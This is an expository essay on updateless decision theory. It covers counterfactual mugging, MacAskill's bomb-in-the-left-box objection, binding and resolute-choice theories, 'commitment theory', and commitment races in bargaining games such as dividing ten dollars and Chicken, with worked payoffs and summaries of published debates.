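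Demski generalizes the example. In Lizard World, powerful lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere else. If an agent's prior gives Lizard World and Earth equal probability, it will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950 to it. If the prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, the reward would have to be worth about $4.95 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, but a broad prior contains many such worlds, and an updateless agent still counts them after observing that it lives on Earth.

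Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. The prior probability of each side is still one half, so a UDT agent that can afford it pays every week forever. Many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish after a hundred weeks, when they have paid $10,000, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

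### Letting the agent revise its prior

*Embedded Agency* concedes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider agents to whom some possibilities have never occurred. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of that possibility. It then switches to the best policy under this revised prior among those consistent with its past actions, still without conditioning on its observations.

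Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. Alice sees that move before making her own. She loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she alone swerves, and breaks even if she alone goes straight. She plans always to go straight, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and first realizes that some predictors are crazy and go straight whatever she does. Let c be the probability she should have assigned at the start to her predictor being crazy. Her expected payoff is −10c if she always goes straight and −1 if she swerves when the predictor goes straight, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice goes straight whatever c is.

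This approach gives a natural answer for the agent that first heard of Omega after the toss. The agent had never considered Omega, so it works out what prior it should have had. If that prior makes heads and tails equally likely and gives little weight to beings like No-mega, the agent pays. But Macé and colleagues assume a theory of which prior an agent should have, and they set logical uncertainty aside, so their proposal does not resolve the case of pi.

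Open-mindedness also lets others exploit Alice. A sane predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define another version of the theory, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever a revision would let someone exploit it this way. Under that version, Alice drives straight at a predictor she now thinks is probably crazy, so they prefer the first version, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

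A reader commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. This is right by Alice's revised prior, which no longer favours her old policy, but other players still have an incentive to choose what she becomes aware of.

Demski's defence of the idea, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, goes further and lets the agent revise its prior as it learns which prior is correct. Demski considers, but does not fully endorse, requiring the agent always to apply UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier date, which keeps moving forward. Such an agent pays for a recent toss but eventually refuses the Omega who comes every week, because the outcome of the toss becomes part of its prior. In the discussion under the post, a contributor to the original proposal pointed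 out that it allowed revision on only two grounds, becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on how to set priors. Omega's weekly visits provide neither, so under the original proposal the agent would keep paying. The moving date is also somewhat arbitrary. An agent that uses its beliefs from a year ago would pay over a coin whose outcome it learned last month but refuse identical terms over one whose outcome it learned two years ago.

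An imagined critic in Demski's essay argues that UDT departs from what looks best after an observation only when the prior supplies a good reason, so an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that a reason drawn from a poor prior may not be a good one, and that no theorem was then known to show that UDT agents would keep UDT if they could rewrite themselves. The second answer is now somewhat weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

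Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. In its opening example, designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and their machine will find out which within seconds. Suppose that under either hypothesis, people care about every possible world, including those where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is worth 100, always making puppies is worth 90, and making whichever people turn out to value is worth 95. A UDT machine makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski's rule instead treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the machine follows the policy of an updateful agent. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, so it can't simply accept a loss under the puppy hypothesis in exchange for a larger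 gain under the rainbow hypothesis.

If the parties to the bargain are the two sides of Omega's coin, an agent following the rule refuses Nesov's offer. Without an agreement, both sides get nothing. A policy of paying would give the heads side $10,000 but cost the tails side $100, so the tails side has no reason to agree. Demski had noted this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that agreeing to some muggings might be part of a larger bargain. In the symmetric version, both sides gain $9,900, so the agent pays.

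A commenter on *Geometric UDT* questioned whether the example shows a mistake. If people care about all possible worlds equally, whichever hypothesis is true, the commenter argued, then rainbows are the better choice because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people want the machine to serve their true values, whatever these are, even when they can't yet state them. Demski also acknowledges a technical weakness in the rule. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product can never rise above zero. The rule then can't favour any improvement over the fallback, even one that would be better under every other hypothesis.

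## The bomb in the left box: is it rational to do what you would have bound yourself to do?

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which the same reasoning leads the agent to its death. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to forecast your choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). She left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever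 predict your behaviour again.

Let V be the value of your life to you in dollars.

| What you do on seeing a bomb | Expected loss by the prior | Loss once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | V ÷ 10²⁴ | V |
| Take Right | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

Judged by the prior, taking Left is the better policy unless V is above $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶. If V is $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average. A UDT agent therefore takes Left, even though it can see the bomb. CDT and EDT agents use the last column and take Right. MacAskill presents the case as an objection to FDT and finds FDT's verdict much less plausible than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT, but the case is an equal problem for UDT.

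If V is $10 million, taking Left remains the better policy even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If she were right only 99% of the time, taking Left would cost $100,000 on average and taking Right $99, so a UDT agent would take Right.

### What the predictor has to foresee

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that what UDT recommends depends on whether the simulated agent sees a bomb, which MacAskill does not specify. If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. An agent with this policy sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, and then it pays the $100. UDT recommends taking Left despite the bomb only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb.

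In that case the simulation sees a bomb too, so an agent looking at a bomb might be the simulation. Suppose the agent cares only about what happens to the real person. If it expects to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does, so it assigns a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ to being real. Even a CDT agent then takes Left. If it expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, so it considers itself equally likely to be either. A CDT agent then takes Right, because an even chance of dying outweighs an even chance of saving $100. So causal reasoning supports whichever choice the agent already expects to make.

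An agent that cares only about itself, whether it is the simulation or the real agent, has a simpler argument for Right. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't affect it, and if it is real, Left will kill it. The commenter thought that humans plausibly have selfish values of this kind, and that UDT can't accommodate them because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

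Another reader replied that such a person, before opening their eyes, would want to bind themselves to take Left, and that taking Right seems correct only because they failed to make this beneficial commitment. The commenter granted this, but answered that since the person made no commitment, taking Right is rational. The commenter saw no reply to this unless someone showed that the selfish values were themselves wrong.

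### Guaranteed payoffs and the losing gambler

MacAskill's main argument rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will get you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking Left violates this principle. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything, but MacAskill replies that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

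Several commenters noticed that the principle also requires the agent to keep its money in Parfit's hitchhiker and to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver has therefore rejected the principle. This reply is fair, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that choosing to burn to death is rational. Someone inclined to think that the agent should both pay the driver and avoid the bomb may want a theory that treats the two cases differently.

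Demski, who commented on a draft, answered that the relevant standard is expected utility calculated from the prior that defines the problem. By that standard, someone who takes Left and burns resembles a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour and lost. The gambler can't call the bet irrational just because they lost. But unlike the gambler, who can no longer withdraw the bet, you can still take Right. A defender of UDT would say that an agent that withdraws whenever it is losing has a different policy, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and put the bomb in the box.

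MacAskill also objects that judging by the prior would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argues that if you judge by the prior, you should still choose avocado. This is a mistake, for the reason Dai's urn illustrated. Judged by the prior, choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer is a better policy than always choosing avocado.

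Before the predictor examined them, CDT and EDT agents would both have accepted an offer to be bound to Left, so binding in advance leads to the same act as UDT. The deadlines for binding are the same as for the transparent boxes. The remaining dispute is whether it is rational to take Left when nothing forces you to.

### Blaming the lack of a way to bind oneself

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends standard decision theory against cases in which its followers predictably end up badly off. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is 1/2 of the apple, the second is 1/4, and so on, and each is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she must leave Eden, which is a loss of 10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and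 an infinite number, so she gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that nothing is wrong with Eve's reasoning. They write that such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self-bind" (quoted in Greene 2013, *Rationality and Success*).

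Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. If a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. The principle favours EDT over CDT, because binding would help EDT agents with the transparent boxes but wouldn't help CDT agents facing a Newcomb prediction made before they were born.

Meacham gives another example in which binding would help EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Either way, betting on the Red Sox is better news, because you win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the ten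 games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7. An EDT agent would also bet on the Yankees if it could bind itself before hearing the predictor. A UDT agent does so without binding itself, because the expected winnings from that policy are $7 under the prior.

The principle also excuses CDT in some cases. Suppose a man is in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and a reliable predictor has told Death which city he will be in the next day. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so if he follows CDT, he keeps turning round. He wastes four hours this way before nightfall makes him hurry to the nearer city. If he had been able to bind himself, he would have picked a city and walked straight there.

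Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle. Being omniscient would help an agent too, but nobody thinks we may ignore a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient. The defence would work if agents who can't bind themselves suffered the same losses under every theory, because a theory isn't at fault for losses that no theory could avoid. But some theories do avoid them. Greene makes a similar objection using Parfit's hitchhiker. A sufficiently charming hitchhiker could persuade the driver to give them a ride whatever she predicted, but we don't attribute the deaths of hitchhikers left in the desert to their lack of charm.

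Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he leans towards the view that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. But this ability can also do harm, as in a game by Arif Ahmed that Schwarz analyses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box. The other box is empty. You take one box or both, and then you bet on whether her prediction was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

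| Your choices | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Under Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent that makes these choices one at a time takes one box. It knows it will then bet on the predictor being right, so it expects $125, and it thinks taking both boxes would have left it with $25.

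Suppose the same agent can choose a whole plan after the prediction. If it is inclined to take one box, the bottom row looks best, at $175. But if it is inclined towards the bottom row, the predictor has probably foreseen that, and the certain $75 in the second row looks better. The only plan it can settle on is to toss a coin to decide between one box and two, and to bet that the predictor was wrong. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin lands, this plan is worth $75 on average. Being able to bind itself has therefore cost the agent $50. A UDT agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and almost always gets $125.

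Schwarz takes the example to show that evaluating plans is misleading when you can't choose a plan. He argues that you control only your present choice and should treat your future choices as you would another person's.

### Theories with the commitment built in

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is one of those that avoid the losses without binding. It rates a strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem, by its cohesive expected utility:

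CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon leaves open whether to use conditional or causal probabilities. A second version replaces the initial utilities with the agent's current ones and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial credences may have been. Someone whose values have changed since birth can then act on their current values.

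People often ask Meacham why an agent should go by its initial credences instead of its current ones. Meacham answers that the question is circular if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. In Meacham's view, a decision theory is justified by giving intuitively correct answers. This makes the bomb a serious problem for cohesive decision theory, since the evidential version prescribes taking Left.

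Meacham also mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. UDT has the same weakness for any agent that might not carry out its policy.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had already defended keeping to beneficial plans. Greene restates Gauthier's theory, constrained maximisation, as the rule that you should perform an act now if, at some earlier time, following a plan that calls for it would have maximised expected utility. This leaves open which earlier time to use. In McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the relevant time is when the agent actually resolved to follow the plan. A resolute agent therefore takes Left if it resolved to do so before the prediction, but takes Right if it first hears of the boxes when it sees the bomb, because it never made a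 resolution.

Greene argues that Meacham's theory fails because initial credences formed without any evidence don't include the date. Suppose a hitchhiker values life at $1,000,000 and would have to pay $1,000. By a causal calculation, paying is the better strategy only if the hitchhiker's initial credence that the driver has yet to make the prediction is above 0.001. If the payment were more than $500,000, even a credence of one half would not be enough.

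Under Greene's own theory, inceptive maximisation, the agent should follow the plan that would have been causally best at the beginning. Greene is inclined to read "the beginning" as the beginning of everything, so that it doesn't matter whether a prediction comes shortly before or shortly after the agent's birth. In the bomb case, the predictor has not yet made her prediction at the beginning of everything, so the agent should take Left.

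The rule "do what you would have bound yourself to do at some earlier time" can give contradictory advice because it doesn't specify the time. In an example of Greene's, a psychologist gives $1,000,000 to people who seem likely to refuse a later offer of $1,000. Even earlier, another psychologist gave $1 billion to those who seemed likely to accept it. Each is right 90% of the time. If you bind yourself between the two predictions, the best plan is to refuse the $1,000, but if you bind yourself before both, the best plan is to accept it, which is worth about $900 million, compared with about $101 million for refusing. A UDT agent accepts the $1,000 without having to choose a time, because its calculation already includes both predictions.

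Someone who defends keeping to beneficial plans could still reject taking Left, by holding that it is rational to keep to a plan only while you are still better off for having adopted it. A hitchhiker who pays is $1,000 poorer, but without the plan they would probably have died in the desert. An agent that leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box gets the million because of its plan. The person who takes Left and burns is much worse off for having their plan, because without it they would have paid $100 and lived. I find this the most natural way to accept paying the driver without accepting Left. But the predictor will foresee that you would abandon your plan on seeing the bomb, so you will almost certainly have to pay the $100. Under the same rule, you would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and give up its expected $4,950.

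### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Critics of UDT can grant that it is good to be the sort of person who takes Left and still deny that taking Left is rational. Parfit called such cases "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading, because the disposition is rational but the act that results from it is not, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

MacAskill develops this into a view called Global CDT, which applies causal reasoning separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else you might want to evaluate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can often tell what sort of person you are. MacAskill compares this to chess, where the aim is to checkmate your opponent, but players do better if they follow rules such as not bringing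 the queen out too early. The best decision procedure to have depends on the world you live in, and MacAskill thinks it will be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar argument about a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1, when you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who are known to refuse are rarely blackmailed, but that doesn't help you, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Agents who refuse may do better if we count the situations they avoid, but those who pay do better if we compare only agents who are already being blackmailed. The two columns of the table at the start give the corresponding figures for the bomb.

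In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them. The man could not have bound himself before his father decided, so if Schwarz is right about FDT, it recommends an act that the man never had a chance to commit himself to.

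Not all philosophers accept that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can be rational to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. Some concern when it is rational not to reconsider a decision. According to others, it can be rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even if it sometimes leads you to choose what you don't prefer. If such resoluteness is possible, rational agents don't need devices to bind them, and these devices are useful only to people who are irrationally irresolute.

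Andreou also suggests that the apparent conflict between good procedures and good acts may come from judging the procedure as a whole but each act at a single moment. If we judge both the same way, the conflict disappears. But in the bomb case, this doesn't tell us which way to judge. Taking Left is best if we judge both by the prior, and taking Right is best if we judge both from the moment we see the bomb.

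Many of Andreou's cases are also easier than the bomb. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement may prefer, each month, to spend a little now and save later. Yet at every stage they would rather save every month than never save. With the bomb, the person who has to carry out the plan gets nothing from it. It is also much harder to argue that you shouldn't reconsider your decision when you can see a bomb.

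### Calling it commitment theory

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, published in July 2026, proposes to keep UDT's recommendations but drop the claim that the final act is rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". The post's "great commitment" is a general precommitment to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The post presents commitment theory as a way to accept the great commitment without claiming that you can change the past or affect other possible worlds.

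The post tests the idea on a revised version of MacAskill's case. The Right box now contains a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up, and the predictor explicitly forecasts what you will do if you see a live bomb in Left. A person who has made the great commitment works out that their past self would have accepted a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. Terrified, they reach for Right but find they can't take it. They feel they could never live with betraying their past self, and they take Left. The author believes people can make such commitments, much as telling yourself in the evening to get up early can make you do it.

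Dai objected in the comments that the proposal abandons the dispute over what "rational" means to make the recommendations easier to accept. Dai cares more about the meaning than the recommendations, partly because it is so unclear what UDT and its relatives recommend in practice. Dai argued that, until we have ruled out a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational, we should not concede that we must make our future selves irrational.

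The author replied that the proposal is mainly a way to start a conversation, since people who accept the smaller claim about commitment can go on to discuss the deeper disagreements. In the post, the author says that this is not their preferred view and that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. The author also offered a compromise in which rationality has two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. This would not be much of a change, because philosophers already separate the choice between CDT and EDT from the choice between updating and not updating. Dai still worried that the new framing might win more people over at first but leave everyone more confused later. Dai also asked whether the author had tried it in conversation, which the author had not.

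### Whether the word makes a practical difference

Whether taking Left is called rational makes no difference to anyone who can reliably bind themselves before the prediction. A UDT agent, a committed CDT agent and a person who has made the great commitment all take Left and nearly always find it empty. An engineer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it has the same reason to make it take Left, even if the engineer calls that choice irrational.

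Whether taking Left is rational could affect whether the commitment holds. Perhaps the person in the post can't take Right because they would rather die than live with the shame. In that case CDT recommends Left too, and the act isn't irrational. Schwarz suggests building agents in much this way, with a strong sense of pride that may lead them to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. Or perhaps the person is unable to move their hand, in which case they no longer have a decision to make. If instead they think their earlier commitment is a good reason to take Left, they accept something like McClennen's resolute choice, and it is hard to see why they should call the act irrational.

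Someone who takes Left for that last reason must also be very sure of it. A commenter on the commitment-theory post argued that nobody can be confident enough in a decision theory to burn for it. Suppose you are 99% sure of UDT and 1% sure of CDT, and you weight their verdicts by these probabilities. If you value your life at $10 million, taking Left gains you 0.99 × $100 = $99 by UDT's standard and costs you about 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 by CDT's. You should therefore take Right, and the predictor will probably have foreseen it. Comparing the verdicts of rival theories in this way is controversial, but the example suggests that someone who keeps questioning what is rational may be unable to make the great commitment.

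The practical difference is clearest for people who commit too late or not at all. MacAskill's predictor is long dead. If she examined you before you made the great commitment, a CDT agent would say that the commitment came too late to keep the bomb out of the box. The post's reply that nobody has predicted real people so accurately doesn't help here, because in the bomb case someone has. A person who first hears of the great commitment while looking at the bomb has no past commitment to be loyal to. If taking Left is rational only for those who have committed themselves, this person should pay the $100 and live, but under UDT they should take Left.

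## Dividing ten dollars: when both players can commit

MacAskill's predictor wants nothing from the person who faces the bomb. In a bargaining game, the other player has its own interests and may also be able to commit, so both players can follow the advice to act as they would have precommitted to act. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10 without talking to each other. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars it named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

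Exact copies that follow UDT both name 5, which gives the largest payoff when both players name the same number. Choosing at random wouldn't help them, because copies that use the same odds get the same amount on average, and with only $10 to share, neither can average more than $5.

Players who are not copies of each other have many possible agreements and prefer different ones. Each of the eleven pairs of whole numbers that add up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who named more would get nothing and one who named less would get less. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players name 10 and get nothing.

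### Why a flexible player attracts demands for nine

Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program before naming a number. One natural program names 5 against a copy of itself and otherwise predicts the other program's number and names the best reply. Against a program that always names 9, it names 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. A player who expects to face this program therefore does better to submit the one that always names 9, and gets $9 instead of $5. If both players reason this way, both submit the program that always names 9 and get nothing.

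A program that always returns 5 doesn't have this weakness. Demanding 9 against it earns nothing, so two players who both submit it are in a program equilibrium. But if the other player would have demanded 9 regardless, the program earns nothing, whereas returning 1 would have earned a dollar.

A UDT agent weighs these two considerations using its prior. Suppose a share s of opponents always name 9. The rest predict the agent's policy, and name 9 if the agent would give way and 5 if it would not. The agent sees the opponent's number but doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces. A policy of giving way earns $1 against every opponent. A policy of always naming 5 earns nothing against the fixed opponents and $5 against the others, an average of 5 × (1 − s) dollars. Refusing to give way is therefore better if s is below 80%.

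### Throwing out the steering wheel

In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 6, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve and get 1. The usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both drivers do this before either sees what the other has done, they crash and each get 0.

Whether a driver should commit depends on how likely the other driver is to do the same. Let c be that probability, and suppose that two drivers who both wait will both swerve and get 3 each. Committing then yields 6 × (1 − c) on average, and waiting yields 1 × c + 3 × (1 − c) = 3 − 2c, so committing is better if c is below 3/4. If both drivers commit with probability 3/4, each gets 1.5 on average and they crash 9 times in 16. Two CDT agents who play Chicken without being able to commit get the same average and crash equally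 often, so the ability to commit only moves the game to an earlier stage.

A driver could wear a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. But a blindfold also commits the driver to act on whatever they believed before putting it on. If two blindfolded drivers each expect the other to swerve, both will drive straight and crash, just as they would if both had thrown out their steering wheels.

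### The race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when agents of this kind meet, choosing only by expected consequences and not caring, for instance, whether their present options are the result of someone's malicious behaviour. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Whichever agent commits first can largely control what the others do.

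Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that works out, just by thinking, that its opponent will name 9 is in the same position as one that has watched the opponent do it, and its best reply is 1. This gives an agent a reason to commit before it has thought much about its opponent. Both agents would be better off if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

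Commitments made in ignorance can clash even when each seemed reasonable. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each rewrite themselves to punish bullying heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

These two standards can divide the ten dollars very differently. Suppose the second player has no use for more than $5, and that the players may claim amounts in cents. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each player $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $10 for the first and $5 for the second, so they receive $6.67 and $3.33. If each player insists on what it thinks is fair, and the first claims $6.67 while the second claims $5, their claims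 add up to $11.67 and both get nothing.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may fail to make better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may make them choose before they are wise enough to choose well. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Why judging by the prior does not help

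UDT chooses as if it had committed at the very start, so it often wins the race to commit against an updateful opponent that can tell what its policy is. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski notes that a UDT agent can bully such an opponent in Chicken and can also refuse to be bullied. UDT runs into difficulty when both agents choose this way.

Suppose a UDT agent has a prior on which 60% of opponents will adapt to whatever it demands and the rest always name 5. Naming 9 is then worth 0.6 × $9 = $5.40 and naming 5 is worth $5, so the agent adopts a policy of naming 9. If its opponent has the same prior and reasons the same way without being a copy, both name 9 and get nothing. If each sees the other's 9 in time to change its own number, an updateful agent would switch to 1 and get a dollar. A UDT agent whose policy is to stand firm, because that makes most opponents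 adapt, will still name 9, so in this case refusing to update makes the outcome worse.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, had already warned against the similar rule of choosing in a simultaneous game as if one were moving first. A player following this rule judges each number by how well it would do if the other player gave the best reply to it. The best reply to 9 is 1, so 9 looks better than 5, and both players name 9. In Chicken, both drive straight. Gibbard contrasts this rule with the usual requirement that a strategy do at least as well as any alternative against the best reply to *that strategy*. Every number from 1 to 9 meets this requirement, so it prevents the mistake but doesn't tell the players which number to name.

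Gibbard attributes the mistake to confusing two meanings of "if I name 9, my opponent will expect 9". A player who is sure that a rational opponent can work out the rational choice can infer that, if 9 is the rational choice, the opponent expects it. It doesn't follow that the opponent would have expected 9 whatever the rational choice was. Gibbard compares the player to someone who never makes arithmetic mistakes and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect them only by stating the right total. That person can infer that if they are going to conclude that the total is $130, it is $130. But it would be absurd to write down $130 just because it is more than $125.

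A defender of UDT can answer that the opponent's expectation does depend on the agent's choice when the opponent is a copy or a good predictor. But two different bargainers can't both be the player whose demand for $9 will be met with a demand for $1. If each agent's M treats its own agent as that player, at least one M is wrong.

Demski concludes more generally that UDT is well defined for a single agent but not for several. It clearly makes sense in a game with one player who may forget things or be uncertain about physical events, but is not uncertain about mathematics. The player's selves at different points have the same prior, so they can coordinate by all going back to it. Different agents may have quite different priors, and an agent that goes back to its own prior can't see which prior the others have gone back to. The copies in the label game could rely on a shared rule for breaking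 ties, but two strangers with eleven ways to divide $10 have no such rule.

In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by learning from repeated games that they either play or imagine. Demski interprets even the proof-searching programs described earlier this way, comparing one of them to a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects. A UDT agent chooses its policy before it learns anything, so it gives up the usual way of finding out which equilibrium it is in. It also has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single act, and do so early enough to influence the other player, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

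More computing power doesn't necessarily help. In the discussion under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant describes a version of UDT that looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get at least so much" and takes the act with the best guarantee. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another participant imagines being a human who plays against this program and whom it can simulate. The human should go straight, because the program will predict this and swerve. To prevent this, the program would have to avoid treating the human's move as fixed even after proving what it is, and nobody knows how to make an agent do this in general.

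Information can't hurt an updateless agent whose prior covers every possibility and which has already found its best policy, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. A real agent has to find its policy by thinking, and thinking about an opponent can reveal what the opponent will demand. The opponent can exploit an agent that lets this affect its own demand, but an agent that ignores it may end up in a clash it could have avoided. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because that decision may also depend on what the agent has learned.

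There is no obvious general rule for which facts an agent should ignore, because the answer depends on what other agents ignore. Being updateless therefore leaves most bargaining problems unsolved, even though it handles counterfactual mugging. Letting the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities helps with some bad commitments. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, grants that this would help an agent that clashed with others only because it had never heard of their bargaining solution. But each agent still has an incentive to keep its demand independent of the other's. Two updateless agents that both do this are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they may not start from the same prior.

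### Refusing to reward a commitment

The simplest reply is that commitment races occur only if agents give in to commitments. If everyone ignored a commitment to demand $9 and named 5 anyway, nobody would gain by making one. Even if the opponent is now a program that can't change its number, refusing punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, as a commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* puts it. Someone who expected a refusal would have had no reason to turn themselves into a "rock" that can only say 9.

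This argument assumes that the earlier decision depended, at least partly, on how the agent would respond. Refusing stops being worthwhile once 80% of opponents would have named 9 regardless. An agent may also have trouble telling whether a 9 depended on its response, since someone who wants to exploit it has a strong incentive to hide where the rock came from. The commenter replies that if this trick became common, agents would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them.

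The post, published in April 2025, originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily avoid the race, since neither side has to simulate the other until it has made a well-considered commitment of its own. A few days later, its author noticed a problem. Suppose an agent refuses unfair demands, except from anyone who committed to one without knowing about this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it can't encourage anyone who has taken it into account. But if agents generally make it, those who commit before thinking about how others will respond will win, which restarts the race.

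The remaining part of the proposal limits the damage when the two players' demands add up to slightly more than $10. Suppose each player can destroy part of what the other receives and has committed to demanding $5.10. Each destroys whatever the other takes above $4.90, plus another 50 cents for every dollar by which its own share falls short of $5.10. If both end up with h, then h = 4.90 − 0.5 × (5.10 − h), so each gets $4.70. The 50-cent penalty makes overreaching costly. Without it, a player who demanded $7 would still get $4.90, the most that any demand could have got from this opponent.

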